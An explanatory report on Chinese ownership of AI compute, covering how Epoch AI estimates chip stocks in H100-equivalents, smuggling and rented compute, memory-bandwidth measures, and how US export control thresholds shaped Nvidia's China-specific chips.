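# Chinese ownership of AI compute: why Chinese customers hold only about 5% of the world's leading AI chips

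## What is AI compute, and what does owning it mean?

At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the combined computing power of the leading AI chips sold in recent years. Together they owned less than any one of the top American technology companies. Both estimates come from *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry.

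An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly multiplying and adding large tables of numbers. Few of the multiplications depend on one another, so a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units can do many at once. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, calls its chips GPUs (graphics processing units), and Google calls its own TPUs. "Compute" is the industry's word for the computing power of a set of these chips.

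Developers need compute to train models. During training, the chips run enormous amounts of text and other data through the model and repeatedly adjust its weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. Developers also need compute for inference, which means running the finished model for users or for their own staff. They use it for many experiments too, in which researchers test ideas, often on a small scale, before committing to a large training run.

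Experiments take up a large share of AI developers' compute. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, split its compute roughly evenly between research and development and serving users in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024, most of its research and development compute went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. Its rival Anthropic uses a larger share of its compute for research. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* put the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.9 billion, with at most 27% going to serving paying customers and about two-thirds or more to training, research and internal use.

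Anthropic manages its chips as one shared pool, and it told investors that customers want more compute than it has. Chips that are serving customers cannot test a new training method at the same time, so a developer short of compute may have to run fewer experiments, do smaller training runs or serve fewer users. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) describes growth in compute, both for the largest training runs and for research as a whole, as a crucial ingredient in AI progress.

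### The parts of an AI chip, and who makes them

The word "chip" can mean a single piece of silicon, called a die, or the whole package that a customer buys. The package contains at least one logic die, which does the arithmetic, and several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which hold the model's weights and the data being processed. Stacking the memory dies fits a lot of memory into a small area. The logic and memory sit side by side on an interposer, usually a piece of silicon with dense copper wiring. Its thousands of short connections carry far more data per second than ordinary memory could send across a circuit board.

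This last step, advanced packaging, also lets designers join several logic dies in one package when they need more computing power than one die can provide. A single logic die can cover only about 850 square millimetres, as Epoch AI notes in a study of Huawei's chips. Nvidia's Blackwell generation has two large logic dies and eight stacks of HBM.

An AI chip's performance depends on the speed of its memory as well as its speed at arithmetic, which is the figure usually quoted. When a chatbot writes an answer, the chip repeatedly reads the model's weights from memory, and if the memory is slow, the arithmetic units sit idle. Memory is also the most expensive component. Epoch AI estimated that in the last quarter of 2025, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) made up 63% of what Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon spent on components for their AI chips, up from 52% in early 2024. Packaging made up 15% and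 the logic dies 13%.

Chips also have to exchange data with each other. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, and each is idle part of the time while it waits for results from others. Designers reduce the waiting by connecting chips in groups with very fast links. Nvidia's NVL72 connects 72 chips in one rack, and Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 chips, each weaker than Nvidia's, across 16 racks.

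The main designers of AI chips are Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and, in China, Huawei. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* covers chips from these five. Designing a chip and making it are mostly separate businesses. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes Nvidia's logic dies and does much of the advanced packaging, while memory companies such as SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea make the HBM. Huawei's domestic suppliers are SMIC for logic dies and CXMT for memory.

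The largest buyers are the hyperscalers, the companies with the biggest data centres. In the United States these are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI estimated that the five owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, and Google alone had about a quarter. The five companies rent some of their compute out, give some to their own AI laboratories and use the rest in their products. Meta, for example, uses large numbers of AI chips to pick posts and advertisements for Instagram. The next largest group of owners is probably the neoclouds, smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI, of which CoreWeave is the biggest.

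### Counting in H100-equivalents

A plain count of chips would mislead, because one model can be many times faster than another. Epoch therefore converts every chip into H100-equivalents (H100e), after the Nvidia H100, a chip that began shipping in 2022. The conversion, as Epoch AI defines it, is:

H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit operations per second of an H100)

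An 8-bit operation is a calculation on numbers that are each stored in eight binary digits. These are less precise than the numbers usually used in scientific computing, but precise enough for much AI work. For chips that cannot calculate in 8-bit numbers, Epoch uses their 16-bit speed.

Huawei's Ascend 950DT runs at roughly half the speed of an H100, so a million of them provide about 500,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) of compute. Google's seventh-generation TPU runs at about 2.3 times the speed of an H100, so a million of those provide about 2.3 million H100e, more than four times as much.

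Memory, links between chips, software and the kind of work all affect how much of a chip's rated peak speed its owner actually gets.

### Owned, located, used and sold

Suppose a cloud company in Singapore bought 10,000 AI chips in 2024, installed them in a data centre in Malaysia and now rents them to a Chinese developer. The chips are Singapore's if counted by owner, Malaysia's if counted by location and China's if counted by user. A table of annual sales would list them only under 2024. All four counts are correct, and a newspaper could describe any of them as a country's share of AI compute.

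The 5% figure counts chips by owner. Epoch assigns chips to the company that appears to control them, without applying a strict legal test. When a developer uses a cloud company's chips, Epoch assigns them to the cloud company. "China" means companies based in mainland China, whether private or state-owned. The figure therefore excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. It also excludes chips smuggled into China.

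Counting compute by location can give quite different shares from counting it by owner. Epoch AI used customs records to estimate in October 2026 that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. The ownership dataset doesn't record where the chips are. American hyperscalers often build data centres in other countries, but most chips owned by Chinese companies are probably in China.

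The gap between owning and using compute is widest at the best-known American developers. Epoch's median estimates are that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025 and Anthropic about 1.2 million, and both rented nearly all of it. For OpenAI, Epoch calculated how many chips of the likely types could run on the 1.9 gigawatts of electrical capacity that the company disclosed. The two companies would barely appear in a ranking of owners, because their chips belong to Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon, Google, CoreWeave and others.

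Financing is part of the reason. OpenAI spent much of 2025 trying to build its own data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn’t finance its data centers*, which drew on reporting by The Information. Lenders offered clearly better terms when a more creditworthy company such as Oracle signed the lease, so OpenAI ended up as the customer.

Google, by contrast, owns more compute than its AI laboratory uses. It owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind used around 1.6 million of these, with a range of 1 to 2.5 million because Google's internal split is uncertain. The rest went to cloud customers and other Google products. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's total. So a company or country that owns many chips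 may use only some of them to build the most advanced models.

A developer that rents chips can lose access to them when the arrangement ends. Anthropic, for example, rents Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100e, from SpaceXAI, a competing developer. After the initial periods of their agreement end in early 2027, either company can cancel on 90 days' notice. Counting chips by owner is therefore a better guide to who will control them next year than counting by user, which shows what a developer can do today.

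The American developers may not remain such pure cases. Anthropic's filing lists five-year leases of TPU equipment from Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, with rent of about $161 billion. The Information's *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its ‘Jalapeño’ AI Chips in SB Energy Data Center* described a plan for OpenAI to install about 300 megawatts of chips of its own design in a building it would lease.

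Chinese developers also rent compute, though less than Chinese companies own. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimated that remote access to data centres abroad supplied about a fifth of China's compute in November 2026.

### Stock and flow

Epoch's ownership figure measures a stock, the total chips that companies have acquired since 2022, while sales in a single quarter or year are a flow. One year's purchases change the total more for AI chips than in most industries, because sales have grown so fast. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

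The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled during 2025, to about 20 million H100e, so about two-thirds of the year-end stock, some 13 million H100e, was added that year. When the stock grows this fast, a buyer's share can fall sharply even if the buyer loses no chips. A company that held 12% of the stock at the end of 2024 and bought nothing in 2025 would have held about 4% by the end of the year.

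Epoch reports that China's share of the world's stock of AI compute has declined over time. Because the stock is a running total, Chinese companies' share of new purchases during the decline must have been smaller than their share of the existing stock, even though the amount they owned kept growing.

Chips are counted in the stock before anyone can use them. Epoch mostly counts them when the seller records the revenue, at which point they may still be at the factory that assembles them into servers. Installing them in a data centre then takes further weeks or months. If the whole delay is about three months, roughly 16 million of the 20 million H100e were running at the end of 2025; if it is six months, only about 12 million were. The effect on China's share depends mainly on whether Chinese buyers wait longer than everyone else. An equal delay would raise China's share slightly, because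 it would exclude the most recent purchases, of which China made a comparatively small part.

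## Where does the 5% figure come from, and do other measures agree?

Nvidia reports its revenue every quarter but doesn't break down its sales by model. Google doesn't disclose how many TPUs it buys, and outsiders know Huawei's output mainly from analysts and news reports. Epoch AI therefore had to estimate the world's stock of AI chips from revenue, prices and other clues, then divide it among owners. Most of the calculation for China is simple enough to repeat by hand.

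### Turning revenue into chips

For Nvidia, You, Somala and Edelman (2025), in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, began with the revenue that the company reports from AI chips and servers, leaving out networking equipment. They split each quarter's revenue among chip models, mostly using what Nvidia told investors, and divided by an average price:

number of chips = revenue from a model ÷ average price of that model

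For February and March 2022, for example, they divide about $1.77 billion in revenue from the A100, Nvidia's leading chip before the H100, by a price of about $12,000 per chip to get about 148,000 chips. An A100 can do a little under a third as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so those chips come to about 47,000 H100e.

The inputs are uncertain. You and colleagues allow for an A100 price between $10,000 and $15,000, because reported prices differ and some include parts of the server. They handle the uncertainty with a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks a random value for each uncertain input from its plausible range, calculates the number of chips, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle result is the headline estimate, and the stated range leaves out the lowest and highest 5% of results. For those two months of A100 sales, the range is 36,000 to 60,000 H100e.

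Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed sales figures in late 2025 that can be used to check the method. He said the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwells, excluding China. The model's estimates for the same period were 4.3 million Hoppers and about 2.5 million Blackwells. A Blackwell counts as roughly 2.5 H100e, so using Huang's numbers would add a little under 1 million H100e to the world's stock of about 20 million and lower China's share by about 0.2 percentage points.

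You and colleagues had to use different methods for other designers' chips. Broadcom supplies Google's TPUs and reports its revenue from AI chips, so they estimated how much of that revenue came from Google and divided it by an estimated price per chip. They based the price on component costs and Broadcom's profit margin. For Amazon's Trainium2 chips, they started from two data-centre campuses that Anthropic uses, which hold about 1.3 million of the chips. They assumed this was about half of all the Trainium2 chips Amazon had installed.

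These estimates affect China's share because they make up much of the world total. In January 2026, Epoch revised its assumptions about which TPU models Google had bought and what it paid, which raised the estimated computing power of all TPUs by 36%. An increase of that size would account for about 1 million of the almost 4 million H100e now estimated for TPUs, and would lower China's share by about 0.3 percentage points even if Chinese companies' holdings stayed the same.

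### Adding up China's chips

Nvidia's sales to China are easier to isolate than its sales to most customers because it designed special models for China to comply with US export controls. It sold the A800 and H800 until October 2023 and the much weaker H20 from February 2024 to April 2025. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assigns all of these to Chinese customers, ignoring about $500 million of H20s that Nvidia sold elsewhere. It also assigns China 10% to 20% of the ordinary A100s sold before the first controls in 2022.

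Nvidia never reported revenue for the A800 and H800 separately, so You and colleagues inferred it from China's share of Nvidia's data-centre sales, which was 19% in the relevant period. They had better evidence for the H20, which brought in about 13% of Nvidia's $102.3 billion revenue from AI chips and servers in the year to January 2025. That is about $13.3 billion, or 1.1 million chips at an average price of $12,200. Analysts quoted by Reuters similarly estimated about 1 million for 2024. Another $4.6 billion of sales in the following quarter adds about 400,000 chips.

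Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s, which together have less computing power than 250,000 H100s. The H200 has more than six times the processing power of an H20, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, and it calculates at the same speed as the H100. Epoch's median estimate for everything that Nvidia officially sold to China from 2022 to 2025 is the equivalent of 400,000 H100s.

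You et al. combined other analysts' counts of Huawei's Ascend chips to estimate about 400,000 910Bs and 50,000 newer 910Cs in 2024, then 200,000 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs in 2025. By their figures, a 910B equals about 0.35 H100e and a 910C a little under 0.8. Epoch AI assigns every Ascend to China. Huawei has offered small numbers to foreign customers, but most countries can buy better American chips, and the US government has warned that buyers of Ascends may face penalties.

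AMD adds very little. It disclosed $390 million of sales to China in 2025 of the MI308X, a chip it had weakened to meet the controls. At $12,000 each, that is about 32,500 chips.

| Chips | H100e |
|---|---|
| Nvidia, official sales, 2022 to 2025 | 400,000 |
| Huawei Ascend, 2024 | 180,000 |
| Huawei Ascend, 2025 | 530,000 |
| AMD MI308X, 2025 | at most 33,000 |
| Total | about 1.1 million |

Adding medians gives only an approximate total, since the median of a sum can differ from the sum of the medians. Epoch's work on smuggling implies a slightly higher total of 1.2 or 1.3 million H100e for the chips China bought legally or made itself.

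The world total also varies a little, between about 20 and 22 million H100e. One reason is that Epoch's ownership data counted about 1 million H100e of Oracle's Nvidia chips twice until 15 April 2026, nine days after Epoch announced the 5% figure (Epoch AI, *Changelog*, 2026). The Chinese share ranges from 5% (1.1 million of 22 million) to 6% (1.2 million of 20 million). The correction raised the share slightly, but "just over 5%" is still a fair description.

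Huawei accounts for more than half of China's total, and analysts disagree most about its chips. For 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 650,000 of the 910C and 150,000 of the 910B, while the brokerage Bernstein expected 350,000 of each. If Bernstein was right, Huawei's chips for that year would be worth about 390,000 H100e instead of 530,000, and China's share would be about 0.7 points lower. The US Commerce Department estimated far fewer, at 200,000 Ascend chips in all. Epoch suspects that this figure covered only chips made entirely within China, whereas Huawei had also used logic dies from TSMC and imported memory. Epoch preferred SemiAnalysis's projection because it was much more detailed. Epoch also assumes that Huawei sold everything it made, which may be too generous.

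### China beside single American companies

Google owns roughly 5 million H100e, more than four times as much as all Chinese companies combined. The five American hyperscalers hold 71% of the world's stock, so the other four have about 9 million H100e together. They average 2.3 million each, about twice China's total.

Some young companies are not far behind China in AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, owned about 850,000 H100e at the end of 2025, including chips waiting for electrical power, or about three-quarters of the Chinese total. The two Memphis data centres of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, held about 550,000 H100e, roughly half the Chinese total. Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100e from Nvidia in the first nine months of 2025, while on the figures above, all the companies in China added about 620,000 in the whole year.

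Chinese customers provided about 13% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024, more than the roughly 11% of its data-centre revenue that came from Meta. But Meta could buy H100s, which Chinese customers could not. At that year's average prices, the H20s sold to Chinese customers provided less than 40% as much computing power per dollar as H100s, so 13% of the revenue paid for only about 5% of the computing power.

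### How the share has moved

Before the controls, Chinese customers bought 10% to 20% of Nvidia's A100s. They still accounted for about a fifth of Nvidia's AI chip revenue through late 2023, while they could buy the A800 and H800, which did arithmetic as fast as the chips they replaced. Chinese customers kept spending when the H20 became the chip they could buy, but they received less computing power. H20 sales largely stopped in April 2025.

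Chinese companies held a little over 500,000 H100e at the end of 2024, calculated by subtracting the roughly 620,000 they added in 2025 from their total at the end of that year. The world's stock at the end of 2024 was about 7 million, so their share was between 7% and 8%. They bought just under 5% of the compute sold in 2025, which lowered their share of the stock to between 5% and 6%. Huawei's large increase in production slowed the decline but did not stop it, because the rest of the world was buying so much more. Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's capacity had grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022.

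Estimates of China's share are less reliable for the years before 2024. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* covers Nvidia from 2022, Google from 2023, and Huawei, Amazon and AMD only from 2024. An early share based on Nvidia alone leaves out Google's large stock of TPUs, which makes China's share look larger, and Huawei's older chips, which makes it look smaller. Adding Google in 2023 lowers China's share even if Chinese customers bought just as many chips as before. These changes in coverage do not affect the fall from 2024 to 2025.

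Epoch AI's ownership series, published in April 2026, ends with the fourth quarter of 2025. China's share by the same definition has almost certainly fallen since. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, and so less than 4% of the total from all designers. Legal imports have added little. If the compute sold each year kept growing 2.5-fold, the world's stock would reach about 52 million H100e by the end of 2026, and China's official Nvidia chips, AMD chips and Ascends would make up less than 4.7% of it.

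### Smuggled chips, and the estimate of 10%

Smuggled chips are probably the largest group of chips inside China that the 5% figure leaves out. Epoch's median estimate, which has a wide range around it, is that smugglers brought in 660,000 H100e in 2024 and 2025. Nvidia sold these chips to other buyers, usually server makers or small cloud companies elsewhere in Asia, so the world total already includes them under other owners. Counting them as China's raises its share to about 8% or 9% without changing the total. Since 30 April 2026, the ownership dataset has shown them as a separate category beside China's official purchases.

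That brings the ownership figure close to Epoch AI's newer estimate that about 10% of the compute added since 2022 is in China. Epoch's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the database behind that estimate, which combines customs records with domestic production data to estimate where chips ended up, regardless of who owns them.

Foreign ownership cannot explain much of the difference between 5% and 10%. An American cloud company with a data centre in mainland China would have to fill it with the weakened chips, and Epoch AI knows of no hyperscaler that has done so. A difference in dates doesn't explain the gap either, because any 2026 purchases included in the import figure should have lowered China's share.

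Smuggling is a much better explanation, because a smuggled server can appear in Chinese import records even when Nvidia's accounts show a buyer in another country. Isabel Juniewicz describes an example in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. A researcher would count most of those servers as Malaysian when working from sales, but as Chinese when working from Chinese import records.

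Customs records are also imperfect, because officials record the value of a server shipment more reliably than the chips inside, and smugglers may not declare a shipment at all. Still, two methods with different weaknesses put the compute inside China at roughly a tenth of the world's, and the 5% figure is best read as the part that Chinese companies acquired openly.

### Counts that include rented chips

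Estimates of all the compute that Chinese companies can use are higher still. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and chips rented abroad, and reached a total of 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That total is 14% of Epoch's figure of 20 million for the world stock.

A second ChinaTalk writer tried to check this number from the demand side, without knowing the first result. *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated how much work Chinese AI systems do, from chatbots to surveillance and video recommendations. Running these systems would take 237,000 H100e working continuously. Allowing for chips that are only 55% busy raises this to about 431,000, and training adds 128,000. The writer then assumed that only 20% of China's chips are working at any moment, which brings the total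 to 2.8 million H100e.

The match between the two totals is weaker support than it looks, because the second total depends heavily on the 20% figure, and the writer considered anything from 10% to 30% plausible. The same workloads would imply 5.6 million H100e at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%, so a supply-side estimate anywhere in that range would have been consistent with them.

A later estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had similar coverage and put the compute available to China in 2026 at 4.6 million H100e, including about 1 million through foreign cloud services, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian trade press article. This is well above ChinaTalk's April figure, but the world's stock has grown too. If that stock reaches about 52 million by the end of the year, China's share would be about 9%.

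### The missing Chinese designers

Huawei is the only Chinese designer in Epoch's data. The data leaves out Cambricon and the chip businesses of Alibaba and Baidu, among others, so the true share must be somewhat higher than 5%, even without counting smuggled or rented chips.

How much higher China's share would be depends on how many chips the missing designers sold and how fast those chips are. One percentage point of the world's stock is about 200,000 H100e, or about 570,000 chips as fast as Huawei's 910B. Huawei sold about 1.25 million Ascends in 2024 and 2025. If the missing designers together sold half as many chips, each as fast as a 910B, they would add about 220,000 H100e and raise China's share by about one point. Even if they sold as many as Huawei, they would add only a little over two points.

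Adding one or two percentage points seems a reasonable guess, which would give Chinese companies 6% to 8% of the world's stock, not counting any smuggled chips.

### Why millions of chips make a small share

Reports that count individual chips make China's market look much larger. The market research firm IDC counted about 4 million AI accelerators sold in China in 2025 and 2.0 million in the first half of 2026. Nvidia sold about 7 million Hoppers and Blackwells outside China in the roughly three years to October 2025.

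These counts give a weak chip the same weight as a strong one. Six H20s do less arithmetic than one H100, and it takes about seven 910Bs to match one Blackwell. If IDC's 4 million accelerators were all as slow as an H20, they would equal less than 670,000 H100e, or about 5% of the compute the world added in 2025. If they were all as fast as a 910B, they would equal 1.4 million H100e, or about 11%.

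A comparison with Google's chips is just as lopsided. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with a combined capacity of 2 million H100e. IDC's count for China in the first half of the year includes about 1.3 million chips from companies other than Nvidia. Even if each were half as fast as an H100, together they would provide only about a third as much compute as that quarter's TPUs.

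Weak chips explain only part of the gap between IDC's count and Epoch's. Epoch's estimate for 2025 contains about 800,000 Ascends, 400,000 H20s and 32,500 AMD chips, or about 1.2 million in total. That leaves about 2.8 million of IDC's accelerators unexplained. Some must come from the Chinese designers that Epoch leaves out, and some may be smuggled. Many are probably lesser Nvidia products. Epoch counts only the leading AI chips, so it excludes gaming cards and low-end data-centre cards such as the L40, although people run AI models on them. If the unexplained chips were all as fast as an H20, they would equal less than 470,000 H100e, or a little over 2% of the world's stock.

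Nvidia's figures for 2026 are even harder to explain. IDC's total for the first half of the year includes 678,000 Nvidia chips, yet Nvidia made hardly any licensed sales to China in that time. US officials had approved exports of 879,868 AI chips from Nvidia and other companies, but a congressional disclosure listed the orders as "not shipped", as Mathur reported in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026).

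Smuggling could account for only part of IDC's number. If all 678,000 were H100s, smugglers would have had to bring in compute over those six months at about four times the rate implied by Epoch's median estimate for the previous two years, or about ten times if the chips were Blackwells. Leftover H20s could account for another part, since a server may reach its final buyer long after Nvidia records the sale. But Nvidia sold only about 400,000 H20s in its last big quarter of sales to China, and most of those had probably reached users by 2026.

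Less powerful cards therefore probably account for a large part of the 678,000, perhaps most of it. They would add little compute, since even if all 678,000 ran at the full speed of an H20, together they would equal only about 110,000 H100e.

### Counting memory instead of arithmetic

Every share so far is based on chips' peak arithmetic speed, which particularly understates what the H20 can do. Nvidia cut the chip's arithmetic speed to satisfy the export rules but left it with very fast memory, which matters a great deal when a chatbot is writing an answer. The H20 can move 4.0 terabytes of data per second between its memory and processor, compared with 3.35 for the H100.

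Chinese companies' share more than doubles if we count chips by memory bandwidth, the rate at which they can move data to and from memory. The 1.5 million H20s then count as about 1.8 million H100s, instead of fewer than 250,000. Huawei rates the 910C at 3.2 terabytes per second and the 910B at about 1.6, so all the Ascends from 2024 and 2025 equal about 900,000 H100s. With Nvidia's older chips, China's total is equivalent to about 2.9 million H100s.

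The rest of the world's total changes much less. A Blackwell B200, for example, has about 2.4 times the memory bandwidth of an H100 and about 2.5 times its arithmetic speed. If that total stays at roughly 19 million, China's share by memory bandwidth is about 13%. This estimate is rough because some TPUs have less bandwidth relative to their arithmetic speed than an H100 does, and the H200 has more.

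How much useful work the chips can do depends on the task, so neither 5% nor 13% measures it fully. Reading a long document and training a model both need a lot of arithmetic, so the H20's processor limits its speed and its fast memory sits idle much of the time. When generating text for a few users at once, an H20 may perform as well as an H100. Most inference involves both kinds of work, so the H20's real value lies somewhere between the two measures.

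Huawei's chips may perform below their ratings. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, found that a 910C performed about 60% as well as an H100, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Epoch counts it as nearly 80% of an H100. Applying DeepSeek's figure to all 650,000 of the 910Cs would remove about 110,000 H100e and lower China's share by about half a percentage point.

In November 2026, Epoch AI published a broader measure, the Inference Performance Index, which rates hardware for inference by its arithmetic speed, memory and speed of communication between chips. Epoch AI reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year by this measure, while its 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6 times. Newer chips caused most of the difference.

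China's H20s should count for more in the index than in a measure of arithmetic speed, because of their memory. But the index also favours the newest American systems, such as Nvidia's racks of 72 closely connected Blackwells, which Chinese companies cannot buy legally. An owner that added no chips during that year would have kept 38% of its original share of the world's arithmetic capacity, but only 22% of its original share of the capacity to run agents. Chinese companies did add chips, mostly Huawei's, but their H20s will still make up a smaller share of the world's capacity each year that other countries install newer systems.

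## How did US export controls shrink what Nvidia could sell to China?

Since October 2022, American companies have needed a government licence to sell their most powerful AI chips to China. Nvidia twice designed chips for China that fell just below the limits, and the US government changed the limits each time to stop them. Chinese customers kept buying what they legally could. In 2024 they spent about $13 billion on a chip with 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, while customers elsewhere bought H100s and began to receive Blackwells.

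### The October 2022 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces US export controls. The government began by sending Nvidia and AMD individual notices in late August 2022 that limited what they could export, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022).

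A general rule followed on 7 October. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) document *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) justifies it by citing China's use of advanced computing in weapons design, military planning and surveillance. Exporters could still apply for licences, but BIS would presume that most applications should be denied. The rule also covered many chips made abroad with American technology, which matters because TSMC makes Nvidia's logic dies in Taiwan. Other parts restricted chipmaking equipment.

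A chip needed a licence only if it met two conditions. Its connections to other chips had to carry at least 600 gigabytes per second, counting both directions but leaving out traffic to memory. It also had to score at least 4,800 on a measure of arithmetic speed. A year later BIS tidied up the definition of this measure and named it total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

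MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed, in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. The formula includes a 2 because manufacturers' data sheets count this as two operations. The score is therefore the speed on the data sheet multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. If a chip scores differently at different lengths, the highest score counts. The rule doesn't count the higher speeds that manufacturers advertise for data with many zeros.

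Nvidia's A100 does 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. Its TPP is the same for 8-bit operations, because it does them twice as fast. The H100 does 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second (Blablová and Rahman, 2025, *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*), so its TPP is about 15,800. The H20, which Nvidia designed later, does 148 trillion, so its TPP is 2,368.

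The A100 was clearly the model for the 2022 limits. It exceeded the arithmetic limit by 4%, and its links to other chips ran at exactly the limit of 600 gigabytes per second.

### Slower links, same arithmetic

A chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions, so Nvidia slowed the links to get below one of them. The A800 is an A100 with links that run at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600, and the H800 is an H100 with links at 400 instead of 900. Both kept their full arithmetic speed, which is mostly what AI developers pay for. Without a licence, Nvidia could therefore sell Chinese companies a chip whose TPP was more than three times the limit.

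Nvidia had to make the change permanent. The 2022 rule covered chips that "are programmable to have" the faster links, so a setting that customers could reverse would not have been enough.

Limiting the speed of the links between chips made some sense as a way to hold back large training runs, in which slow links leave chips waiting for each other. But developers can reduce the waiting by having chips exchange less data, or exchange it while they are calculating. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s. Slow links also matter little when a model is small enough to run on one chip or a few.

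Prices suggest that Chinese buyers didn't consider the H800 much of a downgrade from the H100. Reuters reported that a server with eight H800s sold for 2 million yuan, or about $280,000 (cited in You et al.), while the research firm SemiAnalysis put the price of a comparable H100 server at about $270,000. China provided 19% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue while these chips were on sale.

The 2022 rule barely reduced Nvidia's sales to China as measured in H100-equivalents (H100e), which count only arithmetic speed. An H800 counts as one H100e, the same as the H100 it replaced. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia officially sold China roughly 400,000 H100e from 2022 to 2025, including about 180,000 from A100s, A800s and H800s. Nvidia sold nearly all of those three chips in less than two years.

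### The October 2023 rule and performance density

BIS closed the gap in October 2023 by dropping the test of link speed and requiring a licence for any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. Export Compliance Daily quotes BIS as explaining that chips below the old limits were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications". The A800, at 4,992, was over the new limit, and the H800 was far over it.

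With only a limit on each chip's arithmetic, Nvidia could have sold China smaller chips in larger numbers. Imagine cutting an H100 into quarters. Each quarter would have a TPP of about 3,960, which is under 4,800, and a customer who bought four would have the arithmetic speed of a whole H100. The law firm Baker McKenzie describes this kind of workaround as the reason for a second measure, performance density:

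performance density = TPP ÷ area of the logic dies in square millimetres

The area includes only dies with modern, non-planar transistors, which all leading AI chips have. The H100's die covers about 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is 15,800 ÷ 814, or about 19. Splitting the chip into quarters wouldn't change its density, because each quarter would have a quarter of the TPP on a quarter of the area. The limit is 5.92, again just below the A100's density of about 6.0. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* that the new threshold was meant to "preempt future workarounds".

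The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) combines the two measures into three levels of control for data-centre chips:

| What the exporter needs | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| A licence | 4,800 or more | any |
| A licence | 1,600 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more |
| To notify BIS first | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| To notify BIS first | 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 to 5.92 |
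| Neither | anything lower | anything lower |

After a notification, the government had 25 days to allow the sale or require a licence, and licence applications for China again faced a presumption of denial. Gaming chips and other chips not meant for data centres were exempt if their TPP was under 4,800.

Density limits also make legal chips expensive to produce. A chip with a TPP of 2,300 needs at least 719 square millimetres of silicon to keep its density under 3.2 and avoid a notification. Nvidia therefore had to use nearly a full-sized die for a chip that delivers about a sixth as much arithmetic as the same area of an H100.

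In the 2023 rule, BIS also required a licence for sales anywhere in the world to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in China. The 2022 controls had applied to chips going to China, so a Chinese cloud company could still have bought H100s for a data centre in Singapore. The change affects China's share of the compute that companies own, because that share includes chips that Chinese companies own in other countries. According to Epoch AI, renting chips abroad was still legal in early 2026.

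### The H20's strong memory

Nvidia responded with the H20, which began shipping in February 2024. It uses the same large die as the H100 but does only 15% as much arithmetic. Its TPP of 2,368 and density of about 2.9 were just below the levels at which Nvidia would have had to notify BIS.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Links to other chips (GB/s) | Licence under 2022 rule | Licence under 2023 rule |
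|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,800 | 19 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,800 | 19 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | No | No |

Nvidia could have doubled the H20's speed on a die of this size and stayed just within the middle level, where a sale required notifying the government. It presumably didn't want to build a product around sales that the government could stop within 25 days.

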